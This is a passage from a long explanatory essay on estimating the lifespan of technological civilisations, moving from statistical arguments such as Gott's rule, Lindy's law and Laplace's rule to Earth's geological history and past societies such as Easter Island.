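If the industrial age is 250 years old, the rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting between about 6 and 9,750 more years. The rule also gives it a 50% chance of lasting at least another 250 years and a 29% chance of ending within a century.

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) reports several tests of his rule. He recorded the 44 plays and musicals running in and around Broadway on the day his earlier paper came out. All 40 that had since closed did so within the predicted limits. The rule was right about 295 of the 313 world leaders in power that day and wrong about 17, with one case undecided.

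The physicist Carlton Caves objects that these tests are of the wrong thing. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that the rule holds for a large sample chosen without regard to age, because about half of such a sample will be in the first half of their lives. That does not make it correct for one thing whose age you know. For that, you need *S*(*t*), the share of similar things that survive to age *t*. The chance that something of age *t* lasts at least *Y* times as long again is

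*S*((1 + *Y*)*t*)/*S*(*t*)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) only if *S*(*t*) falls in inverse proportion to age, which is not true of anything with a natural lifespan. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department and chose the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves would have won all six bets, because every dog died before reaching twice its age at the time of the offer.

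Gott answers that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He accepts that lifespan data give better predictions where they exist, but there are none for other technological species, so he thinks his rule may be the best available. Caves agrees that the rule is the best choice for something with no identifiable time scale. But industrial civilisation does have identifiable time scales. For example, energy use on Earth cannot grow by 2% a year for another thousand years, so an industrial age that depends on such growth has much less than 9,750 years left.

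The estimate also depends on whether you time the species or its industry. Gott applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and estimated that it would last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million. That does not contradict the figure for the industrial age, because people could outlive industry. The industrial age might also end without a disaster, if something better replaced it.

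### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to go on lasting. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, traces the name to a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long one another's shows would run. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply it to signals that someone has to keep producing, such as radio transmissions. They assume that the number of signals lasting *L* years is proportional to *L*^−α. If the expected remaining life is *a* times the present age, then

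α = 2 + 1/*a*

The hazard rate at age *t* is (α − 1)/*t*. If something is expected to last as long again as it already has (*a* = 1), α is 3. Its risk would be 0.8% a year at 250 years old and 0.08% a year at 2,500. Gott's rule corresponds to an α of 2, which halves the risk at every age.

Lindy's law therefore describes a kind of dangerous period, in which the risk is highest at the start and then falls, but too slowly for any civilisation to survive indefinitely. The law is not evidence that civilisations follow this pattern. Balbi and Grimaldi expect long-lived signals to be rare because running a transmitter for longer takes more energy. That reason has little to do with whether the transmitter's builders ruin their planet.

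A signal that lasts longer is more likely to be passing Earth now, so astronomers usually expect the first one they detect to have lasted a very long time. In Balbi and Grimaldi's model, however, an α of 3 makes short signals so much more common that the first one detected would, with 95% probability, have lasted less than 20 years. The figure is that low partly because they set the shortest possible signal at one year. If the shortest lasted a century, the figure would be 2,000 years.

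They also estimate that if α is above about 2, the galaxy would have to produce about one new signal a year for us to be able to detect one now. If a new civilisation appeared every ten years and usually fell silent within a few years, the galaxy would probably look empty to us, even though a billion civilisations would have appeared over its history.

### Are we a typical technological species?

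In *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2017), the mathematician Daniel Whitmire argues that the typical technological species goes extinct within about 500 years and destroys its planet's biosphere in the process. He assumes that we are typical of all the technological species that exist now. We are the first technological species on our planet, and we are young, having had electronics and the power to alter the planet for only about a century. If we are typical, most other technological species are also young and the first on their planets.

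To see what being first implies, suppose that species normally die out and leave the biosphere intact. Earth will remain fit for people for another 1.3 billion years or so. Evolution took about 360 million years to get from the first land animals to us, and about 60 million from the forerunners of the primates. At those rates, Earth has time for between 4.6 and 23 technological species, and only one can be first. If extinction normally destroys the biosphere, every technological species is the first on its planet. Whitmire starts from even odds between the two cases. With *N* opportunities per planet, the chance that extinction normally takes the biosphere with it is then

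1/(1 + 1/*N*)

or between 82% and 96%.

A starting probability of 50% that species destroy their biospheres is far too high, since nobody knows of a way for people to do it. Whitmire's example is a loss of oxygen after photosynthesis stops, which he says would take several thousand years. With a starting probability of 1%, the same calculation gives between 4% and 19%.

Technological species might also evolve so rarely that few planets ever produce one, in which case nearly all such species would be the first on their planet. Whitmire rejects this because he would expect such an unlikely species to appear near the end of its planet's habitable period, whereas we appeared in the first 4% to 22% of ours. But if the obstacle is a single rare event, it is equally likely to happen at any time, and the chance of it happening as early as it did here is up to 22%.

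*The Case for Technosignatures*, by contrast, argues that technology on Earth could have a long future even if humans go extinct. As long as animals survive, another species might develop technology and keep it, perhaps for much longer than we do.

Whitmire estimates how long technological species last from how young ours is. If we are typical, our age of 100 years should fall within the middle 95% of ages for such species. If ages were spread evenly up to a billion years, it would fall outside that range, because only one species in ten million would be as young as we are. If they were spread evenly up to 4,000 years, our age would just fall within it. Whitmire's figure of 500 years comes from a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on 100 years.

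One objection is that any species would think of this argument while it was young. If every technological species lasted a billion years and did Whitmire's calculation in its first century, they would all wrongly conclude that technological species are short-lived. Whitmire (2018), in a follow-up on this anthropic selection effect, accepts that all young species would reason this way. He replies that we also belong to the class of all technological species, and should assume we are typical of that larger class unless we have evidence otherwise. College students, for instance, are by definition of college age, but that age is also unremarkable among people in general.

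The reply shows that a member of a young group can be typical of everyone, but not that we are typical. We can't check this as a student could, by looking up other people's ages, because we know of no other technological species. If species always ask the question early, we are equally likely to be young when we ask it whether species last for centuries or for a billion years, so our youth isn't evidence for either lifespan over the other.

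Whitmire makes a similar objection to a better-known argument from typicality, the Doomsday Argument, which treats you as a random draw from all the people who will ever be born. Roman's version starts from 60 billion births so far. There is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% of people, so the total should be below 1.2 trillion. Depending on future birth rates, humanity would have thousands to millions of years left, a range that Roman considers too wide to be informative. Whitmire objects that you were not drawn from a pool that includes people who do not exist yet. But humanity was not drawn at random from the technological species that exist now, either, so treating it as typical of them has a similar problem.

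Even if we grant the random draw, living early in a species' history is not always a sign that the species will end soon. If half of all species last 500 years and half last five million, with equal populations at every stage, then half of the individuals who live in their species' first 250 years belong to long-lived species. Living that early is therefore no reason to expect an early end. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* explains that the argument has force only if you do not know how long species typically last, for instance because you are unsure whether they tend to use advanced technology to destroy themselves or their environment.

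In that situation, if all species last 500 years, half of all individuals live in their species' first 250 years. If all species last five million years, only one in 20,000 does. Being early would then favour short lifetimes by 10,000 to one. But long-lived species would also contain 10,000 times as many individuals. Philosophers disagree about whether you are more likely to find yourself in a world that contains more people, and no astronomical observation can settle the question. If you are, the two effects cancel and the odds are even again.

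A related argument starts from the claim that this era will settle humanity's future. If it will, we are among the most important people who will ever live, which seems very unlikely in advance unless there will not be many more people. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, finds that this argument avoids the crucial flaw in the Doomsday Argument, but thinks we still need not accept its conclusion.

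### Laplace's rule and nuclear war

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). There have been 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945, so the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or 1.2%, for the next year. The chance of getting through the next 100 years is

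(81 + 1)/(81 + 100 + 1) = 45%

which leaves a 55% chance of war. Gott's rule also gives 55% for the end of an 81-year peace within a century.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first trial, every yearly chance from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. That means an average expectation of 50% a year, which hardly anyone would have held about nuclear war in 1945. A more flexible version lets you choose the starting point. Suppose that before seeing any evidence you expected wars at an average rate of one every τ years, but were very unsure of it (the rate has an exponential distribution). After 81 peaceful years, the chance of a war in the next 100 is

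100/(181 + τ)

This reproduces Laplace's 55% when τ is one year. It gives 36% when τ is a hundred years and 8% when τ is a thousand years.

The peaceful years lower the estimate much only if one started out expecting war very soon. With τ at one year, they reduce the chance of war within a century from 99% to 55%, but with τ at a thousand years, they reduce it only from 9.1% to 8.5%. The result therefore depends largely on τ, and the record since 1945 gives no way to choose it. Counting peaceful years also treats a year with a near-accident the same as a quiet one. These figures cover nuclear war of any size, including wars that might do little lasting damage to the environment.

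### The natural extinction rate

The record of surviving natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes is much longer. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimates on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the risk is probably below that. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, so the risk is probably below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

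These are upper limits, and the real natural risk may be much smaller. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction from human causes would be at least 87 times the natural risk if the limit of one in 87,000 is right, and at least 870 times if the longer record is a fair guide. If technological species typically last only a few centuries, natural causes cannot explain it unless their planets are far more dangerous than ours.

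The same method gives almost no reassurance about human-made dangers, because the record is so short. Humanity's survival over 250 years of industry shows only that the risk of extinction from industry was probably below about 0.9% a year. For the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the limit is about 2.8% a year. An extinction risk near either limit would be enormous, but the record alone cannot rule it out.

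### What survivors can learn from having survived

A civilisation can look back on its record only if it has survived. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each face a 90% chance of destroying themselves in their first two centuries, and another 1,000 face a 10% chance. After two centuries, about 100 of the first group and 900 of the second are left. All of them have the same record of survival, including the 100 or so that had only a 10% chance of surviving.

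People cannot find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. Some researchers think this creates a bias called the anthropic shadow, a term that EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* traces to a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. For example, asteroids large enough to kill everyone might be common, but nobody could discover that one had hit Earth a thousand years ago. An estimate based on Earth's recent history would then make such impacts look rarer than they are.

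The philosopher Teruji Thomas, however, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. Someone might agree because, in the example above, nine survivors in ten come from the safer group. A survivor that does not know its group can then take its survival as good evidence of safety, although this misleads the hundred survivors from the riskier group. Believers in the shadow can answer that anyone who asks the question must have survived, whatever the risk was, so survival cannot favour either group. As with the Doomsday Argument, the disagreement depends on whether your own existence counts as evidence.

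Both sides can avoid survivorship bias by using evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon, which would still be there if an asteroid had wiped out humanity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the bias is unlikely to affect their limits, which agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and with how long other human-like species lasted.

The shadow is also weaker for disasters that leave many people alive. Suppose there was an even chance of a nuclear war by now, and that such a war would have halved the population. Counting the people alive today in both possible outcomes, two-thirds would remember only peace, compared with half if the war had killed nobody. The deaths would therefore make peace seem only a little more likely than it was. If the war would have killed everyone, all the people able to look back would remember only peace, however likely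 the war had been.

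## How life changed the planet before humans

Other organisms changed the whole planet long before humans did. Microbes added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, and land plants may later have helped to wipe out much of the life in the sea. Earth's rocks give some idea of how living things damage their own environment and how much damage the rest of life can survive.

### The Great Oxidation Event

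For roughly its first two billion years, Earth had almost no oxygen in its air. Some bacteria already lived by photosynthesis, but they got the hydrogen they needed from substances such as hydrogen sulphide. The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a way of getting it from water, which is far more plentiful:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

CH₂O stands for organic matter such as sugar, and the oxygen is waste. Organic matter soon uses up most of this oxygen as it rots, and some is left over only if mud buries the organic matter first. On the early Earth, volcanic gases and other chemicals reacted with most of what was left. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, estimate that oxygen rising from a patch of sea full of cyanobacteria would have lasted only about four hours in the air as it drifted downwind.

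*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) puts the delay between the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise in oxygen at about half a billion years. At first, more life may have meant more methane instead of more oxygen. Sunlight broke up some of the methane and its hydrogen escaped into space, which left less material on Earth for oxygen to react with. The supply of such material from the planet's interior was also shrinking. Once oxygen passed a few parts per million, it increased quickly. The delay may have been much longer, as *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) suggests that this kind of photosynthesis could be 3.5 billion years old.

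Geologists date the rise of oxygen from sulphur in old rocks. When ultraviolet light breaks up volcanic sulphur dioxide, it produces an unusual mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. That mix survives into sediments only if the air has less than about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* (Alcott, Mills and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the transition to 2.43 billion years ago and its end to 2.06 billion. The sulphur signal vanishes and returns more than once between those dates, so oxygen probably came and went before it became permanent around 2.22 billion years ago.

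Alcott and colleagues explain this instability with phosphorus, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea. Melting glaciers washed phosphorus off the land, microbes flourished, and oxygen rose. The oxygen weathered rocks, which brought sulphate into the sea, where other microbes turned it into hydrogen sulphide. That released more phosphorus from the mud and raised oxygen further. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped the phosphorus again, growth slowed and oxygen fell. Even after the permanent rise, oxygen may have reached as much as 40% of today's level and then collapsed, according to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*.

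Ice spread over much of the planet several times during this period and at least once came close to the equator. The oxygen that cyanobacteria released as waste may have caused these ice ages. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, and Kasting and Ji think the early atmosphere contained 100 to 1,000 parts per million of it, compared with about 2 today. That would have warmed the planet by 6 to 12 °C at a time when the Sun was fainter. Oxygen destroys methane, so it could have removed much of this warming.

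The timing fits the idea that rising oxygen cooled the planet by removing methane. Recent work cited by Watson suggests that oxygen began to rise before the ice spread, and a second rise in oxygen, 800 to 600 million years ago, coincided with another series of global glaciations. But nobody knows how much methane there was. Some of the models that Kasting and Ji review give 1 part per million or less just before the oxygen rose, in which case losing the methane would have caused hardly any cooling.

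Volcanoes probably ended the worst glaciations. Rain and rock normally remove carbon dioxide from the air, but ice largely prevents this, so volcanic carbon dioxide builds up until the ice melts. The model in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* suggests that one of these recoveries needed at least 0.2 atmospheres of carbon dioxide, more than 400 times today's amount.

Popular accounts often describe the Great Oxidation as a mass extinction. Oxygen poisons cells that have no defence against it, and most microbes of the time had lived without it. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, therefore think it very likely that a mass extinction took place, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. Microbes leave few fossils, and nobody can count the species that died out. Many microbes that could not tolerate oxygen survived where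 there was none, and their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts.

The species that could use oxygen gained a great deal. Frank and Sullivan note that breathing oxygen is about sixteen times as efficient at producing the molecule that powers cells. Complex cells, nearly all of which need oxygen, appeared fairly soon afterwards, but large animals took well over a billion years longer. Most microbes alive at the time would have been better off without the rise in oxygen. Humans can easily see it as progress because they descend from the organisms that benefited.

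The case of the cyanobacteria supports one part of the claim about dangerous periods, that an organism can gain the power to transform its planet and use it simply by living, because its waste is harmful. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) suggests that human changes to the planet may likewise be a predictable stage for any planet with a technological species that uses a lot of energy. But the cyanobacteria took hundreds of millions of years to change the air, and they did not destroy themselves. They are still among the most abundant organisms on Earth.

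### Land plants and the Devonian extinctions

Plants may have caused a similar crisis when they spread over the land. During the Devonian period, which ended 359 million years ago, they evolved deeper roots, and later seeds, which let them move from wet lowlands into dry uplands. Roots break up rock and release nutrients. Rivers carried these nutrients to the sea, where they fed enormous blooms of algae, and the rotting algae used up the oxygen in the water. Much of the dead matter was buried in sediment, which kept its carbon out of the atmosphere and cooled the climate. Frank and Sullivan say that about 75% of all species went extinct. Algeo and Shen say that the extinctions mainly affected tropical marine life.

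Algeo and Shen think this explanation, which Algeo helped propose in 1995, accounts for the evidence better than volcanoes or an asteroid do. Both would have released carbon and warmed the planet over the long run, but carbon isotopes and temperature records from the time show carbon burial and cooling.

Critics object that plants spread over tens of millions of years, whereas each crisis lasted between about 50,000 and a few hundred thousand years. Algeo and Shen reply that species spread in bursts. A modern invasive species can cross a continent in 10 to 1,000 years. This shows that a sudden crisis is possible, but Algeo and Shen have not identified a new group of plants that clearly appeared just before one. Plants might instead have weakened marine life gradually, leaving it vulnerable to some other event.

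### Gaia and Medea

Two hypotheses draw opposite general conclusions from cases like these. In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that life keeps its planet habitable. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes them as writing that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" soon after it began. In *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the woman in Greek myth who killed her own children, the palaeontologist Peter Ward argued that life tends to destroy itself. His examples include the Great Oxidation and the global glaciations.

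The biologist Ford Doolittle raised the main theoretical objection to Gaia in a 1981 review, which *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* quotes at length. Lovelock's idea seemed to require natural selection to favour organisms that help regulate the planet. But a microbe that improves the air also improves it for its competitors, so it need not leave more offspring than they do. Selection also cannot act on the planet as a whole, since Earth does not reproduce or compete with other planets.

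*The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) describes how life and its environment could become more stable without selection between planets. An unstable combination of organisms and environment keeps changing until it happens to reach a stable one, which by definition lasts longer. Some species and recycling systems survive each upheaval, so the next round of change does not start from nothing. In computer models of this process, ecosystems tend to become larger, more diverse and harder to disrupt, and the upheavals become rarer. Lenton describes this as a tendency with setbacks, and counts present human activity as one of the times when life destabilises its planet.

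The hypotheses predict different long-term trends. If Gaia is right, crises caused by life should become less frequent and extinction rates should decline, as Lenton says they have. An inhabited planet should also usually stay habitable for longer than a lifeless one. If Medea is right, new kinds of organism should keep causing crises, and life should shorten the time its planet stays habitable. Ward expects that as the Sun brightens, life will help remove so much carbon dioxide from the air that plants starve.

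Earth's history cannot settle whether the Gaia or the Medea hypothesis is right. The Great Oxidation fits the Medea hypothesis, and Kasting and Ji suggest that life's influence on the climate may have been "generally destabilizing". The planet's recoveries seem to fit the Gaia hypothesis, but the volcanoes and weathering that ended the glaciations would stabilise a planet to some extent even without life. Because of survivorship bias, we would also see a long run of recoveries under either hypothesis. To decide between them, astronomers would need to compare many inhabited and lifeless planets.

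Neither hypothesis gives a species that damages its planet much reason to expect that it will survive. In Lenton's account, stability can return because whatever was disrupting it disappears.

### Natural carbon releases

Volcanoes caused the closest natural parallels to the burning of fossil fuels. About 252 million years ago, enormous eruptions in Siberia heated rocks rich in coal and other carbon. The resulting end-Permian extinction killed about 96% of species through warming, acidification and loss of oxygen in the sea, according to Frank and Sullivan. *The Silurian Hypothesis* (Schmidt and Frank, 2018) reports that this extinction lasted about 60,000 years. It also describes a smaller event 56 million years ago, the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, when the planet warmed by 5 to 7 °C and took 100,000 to 200,000 years to return to normal.

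Researchers estimate the size of such releases from isotopes. Carbon from living things, and from the fuels that form from them, has less of the heavy isotope carbon-13 than most carbon in the sea, so a large release makes the carbon in seashells lighter. But a small release of very light carbon, such as that in methane, could cause the same change as a large release of volcanic carbon, which is less light. Richard Zeebe and colleagues (2016) and Marcus Gutjahr and colleagues (2017) reached very different figures for the event 56 million years ago. Ying Cui and colleagues (2021) estimated the end-Permian release.

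| Release | Total carbon (billion tonnes) | Yearly rate (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million years ago (Zeebe and colleagues) | 2,500 to 4,500 | at most 1.1 |
| 56 million years ago (Gutjahr and colleagues) | over 10,000 | about 0.6 at its peak |
| End-Permian (Cui and colleagues) | 36,000 | about 5 |
| Fossil fuels | about 500 so far | about 10 today |

People have released at most a fifth as much carbon as the event 56 million years ago, but they are releasing it at least nine times as fast. They have released just over 1% as much as the end-Permian eruptions, but are releasing it about twice as fast. At today's rate, the total would reach 2,500 billion tonnes in 200 years and 36,000 billion tonnes in about 3,500 years. Fossil fuels would probably run out before the total reached 36,000 billion tonnes, because a common estimate of the carbon in all usable fossil fuels is around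 5,000 billion tonnes.

The speed of a release matters because the sea takes thousands of years to neutralise added acid by dissolving chalky sediments. A slow release also gives species more time to move or adapt.

The comparison between present and ancient emission rates is uncertain because the ancient rates are averages or peaks smoothed over long periods, and eruptions come in bursts. Schmidt and Frank point out that burrowing animals mix the seabed, and that geologists may be unable to recognise a change that took only a few centuries. Present emissions are much faster than the average rate of these ancient releases, but emissions in a single century of the Siberian eruptions might have been as fast as ours.

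### Rothman's threshold

The geophysicist Daniel Rothman has proposed a limit beyond which a disturbance of the carbon cycle leads to mass extinction. In *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017), he compared 31 disturbances from the past 542 million years by size and duration. The disturbances associated with four of the five great mass extinctions exceeded the limit, and most of the others did not.

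For slow disturbances, the limit is on how fast carbon enters the sea, because the sea can absorb almost any amount if it arrives gradually enough. Disturbances shorter than about 10,000 years give the sea no time to adjust, so the limit is on the total amount added. Rothman calculated that this limit for today's ocean is about 310 billion tonnes of carbon, less than 1% of what the ocean already contains. He expected people to have added between 300 and 500 billion tonnes by 2100. Crossing the limit would not cause an immediate mass extinction, and he thought the consequences might take 10,000 years to develop.

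In a second paper from 2019, he suggested why there might be a threshold. In his model, the ocean's carbon cycle is excitable, somewhat like a nerve cell. A small disturbance fades, but one above a certain size sets off a large response whose strength depends on the ocean's own chemistry and hardly at all on the size of the disturbance.

There are several reasons to doubt the number. The ancient disturbances mostly lasted tens of thousands of years or more, so applying the limit to a single century is a long extrapolation. Their sizes are estimated from isotopes, with the ambiguity described above. A mass extinction can also cause a disturbance in the carbon cycle rather than result from one. Algeo and Shen mention that carbon isotopes shifted after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, and other researchers have linked this shift to the collapse of life in the sea. Algeo and Shen also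 criticise explaining all mass extinctions in the same way, since some involved warming and others cooling.

The event 56 million years ago does not fit Rothman's limit easily. If Zeebe and colleagues are right that at least 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon entered the air and sea within several thousand years, the release was about eight times the limit. Between 30% and 50% of one group of tiny seabed organisms died out, but there was no mass extinction, and mammals spread across North America. Either the carbon arrived much more slowly than they estimate, or crossing the limit does not always lead to a mass extinction. Crossing it is therefore better treated as a reason for concern than as a forecast of mass extinction.

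### Traces of an earlier civilisation

Because ancient warmings resemble today's, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether an industrial civilisation could have existed on Earth millions of years before humans. They called this the Silurian hypothesis, after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They strongly doubt that such a civilisation existed, but wanted to know whether we would have noticed the evidence if it had.

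Buildings and machines from a civilisation millions of years ago would almost certainly be gone. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface today, and the oldest large area of land still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old. Nearly all seabed older than 170 million years has sunk back into the Earth's interior. Fossils are little help, because people have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs from an era that lasted more than 150 million years. A species that existed for as short a time as humans have could easily be missing from the fossil record. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would probably never find objects or bodies from a civilisation that existed more than about four million years ago.

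Chemical traces would last longer. Our own civilisation will leave a layer in the seabed a few centimetres thick, with:

- lighter carbon from fossil fuels, and isotopes of oxygen that show warming;
- changes in nitrogen from fertiliser, and more metals such as lead and chromium;
- a sudden spread of rats, mice and other animals that live alongside people, and the disappearance of many other species;
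- plastics and synthetic chemicals, if they survive that long.

A large nuclear war would leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 81 million years. About 62% of it would remain after 56 million years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests also looking for the remains of very large mines.

The traces that any industrial species is most likely to leave are also the least distinctive. Almost any civilisation might burn fossil fuels, which releases lighter carbon and causes warming, but volcanoes do both too. Plastics would be much better evidence, but another species might never have invented them. Most of the changes that geologists have found from 56 million years ago match those that Schmidt and Frank expect people to leave. They therefore warn against assuming that a civilisation was responsible whenever another explanation is missing.

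So the absence of traces is weak evidence against an earlier civilisation. If geologists had only a one in twenty chance of having recognised one by now, failing to find it would lower the odds that it existed by just 5%. This matters for Whitmire's argument, which relies on humans being the first technological species on Earth. The better reason to think humans were first is that no known fossil animal looks like the ancestor of a species that could build a civilisation, though Schmidt and Frank leave the search for such fossils to others.

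The geological record might also be misleading about how civilisations end. Schmidt and Frank observe that a civilisation has to become less wasteful to last, so a long-lived one might leave little more behind than one that burned its fuel and collapsed within centuries. Geologists would be most likely to find the civilisations that did the most damage.

### Survival and recovery

Complex life has survived much larger shocks than the one people have caused so far. Frank and Sullivan list losses of 75% to 96% of species in the five great mass extinctions, while Algeo and Shen estimate that perhaps 1 to 2% have been lost in modern times. After each mass extinction, life eventually became more diverse than before. This supports the view that making a planet uninhabitable is far harder than ruining a civilisation, although survivorship bias weakens this evidence too.

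Recovery, however, was slow. In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil compared the rates at which groups of animals appeared and disappeared in the fossil record, and found that new groups appeared fastest about ten million years after an extinction peaked, which is 2,000 times as long as written history. Even the climate took 100,000 years or more to recover from the warming 56 million years ago. A civilisation needs harvests every year, so it can't wait for either kind of recovery.

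## Past societies that damaged their land

People damaged their surroundings long before they had industry. They hunted large animals to extinction, cleared forests and wore out soils, and some of their societies later collapsed. If such damage usually caused societies to collapse, history would support the claim that civilisations tend to destroy themselves this way.

### The loss of large animals

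The first continent-scale damage was probably the loss of large mammals. In 2004 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms that died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. Australia lost 88% of its large-mammal genera, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 36% and Africa 18%. Animals in Africa and much of Eurasia had lived alongside humans and their relatives for more than a million years, while those in Australia and the Americas had never met skilled hunters.

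The climate was changing too, especially in North America, where many species disappeared during the sharp temperature swings at the end of the last ice age. Islands provide clearer cases. New Zealand lost all its moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement. The climate changed little in that time, and the country probably held no more than a few thousand people. On Madagascar the causes were mixed. According to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, people who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering had little effect on the large animals. The decline began with a drier climate in the driest region and with the arrival of farmers and herders in wetter ones. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out the remaining large animals across the island.

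Hunters can wipe out a slow-breeding species without killing many animals at a time. If deaths exceed births by 1% a year, a population of a million falls to one animal in less than 1,400 years. Over thirty years it shrinks by only about a quarter, which a hunter might put down to bad luck. People could therefore do lasting damage to a continent before they began farming. The hunters who did so survived because they could eat other things.

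### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, covers 164 square kilometres and lies about 1,900 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land. Its Polynesian settlers carved hundreds of giant stone statues. The geographer Jared Diamond wrote in Discover magazine that "Easter Island is Earth writ small," and his *Easter Island's End* (1995) made the island the standard example of a society that ruined itself by destroying its environment.

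The evidence for environmental damage on Easter Island was strong. Ancient pollen shows that a forest with many large palms had covered the island for at least 30,000 years, and Diamond dated the palm's extinction to shortly after 1400. Nearly a third of the bones in early rubbish heaps came from porpoises, but porpoise bones disappeared from the heaps around 1500, presumably because nobody could build seagoing canoes any more. Every native species of land bird died out.

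The evidence for a population crash was much less direct. Archaeologists had estimated from the number of statues and settlements that 7,000 or even 20,000 people once lived on Easter Island, whereas early European visitors saw about 2,000. Diamond concluded that the population began to crash around 1700, amid war and cannibalism, and fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size. He suspected that nobody stopped the felling because chiefs and carvers depended on it and because the forest shrank too slowly for one generation to notice.

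The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blame much of the deforestation on rats the settlers brought. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), they calculate that the rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years and stopped the palms from regenerating by eating 95% of their seeds. That would be nearly 700 rats per hectare, which is hard to believe, though a smaller number might still have eaten most of the nuts. Critics such as Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork think that rats mattered little compared with people. But Diamond had already reported that rats had gnawed every palm nut found preserved in the island's caves, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the deforestation rats caused.

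A more important disagreement is whether the islanders needed the forest. In Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*, Lipo argues that they did not, because their crops grew on cleared land and palm trunks were no use for canoes, houses or firewood. As the soil lost nutrients, farmers spread broken rock over their fields, which kept in moisture and released minerals. The deforestation model that Bologna and Aquino adapted assumes instead that fewer trees can support fewer people. The porpoise bones fit Lipo's account less well, because they suggest that the islanders lost a major source of meat when they ran out of wood for large canoes, whichever tree it had come from.

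The best test of whether the population crashed comes from DNA. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) analysed the genomes of 15 islanders probably born before the 1860s. A crash leaves a trace in later generations because the descendants of a few survivors share more ancestors and so inherit more of the same stretches of DNA. The researchers simulated populations with and without a crash in the 1600s and compared them with the real genomes. The comparison ruled out crashes that left only 10% to 50% of the population, and a population that never crashed matched best. A second measure, which used stretches of DNA that a person inherits in identical form from both parents, ruled out only crashes that left 20% or less. A loss of a third of the population is therefore still possible, but Diamond's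 fall to a quarter or less is very hard to defend.

A satellite survey of the island's rock gardens cannot set a limit on its population. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) calculated that the gardens could have fed at most about 3,900 people, compared with an earlier estimate of more than 16,000. But the gardens they mapped cover 0.76 square kilometres, which is 76 hectares, and their calculation uses 760 hectares. 76 hectares could have fed only about 390 people, far fewer than Europeans saw, so either most of the food came from elsewhere or the map misses most of the gardens.

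Researchers have also estimated past populations by counting radiocarbon dates from each period, assuming that more people leave more charcoal and other remains. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used 244 dates and found three population declines, the first of them before Europeans arrived. They linked the declines to climate, which affected how much food there was per person, more than to anything the islanders did. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* attributes such dips to calibration and sampling error. Its data were too sparse to separate the effects of climate and deforestation, but none of its fitted models produced a collapse before European contact.

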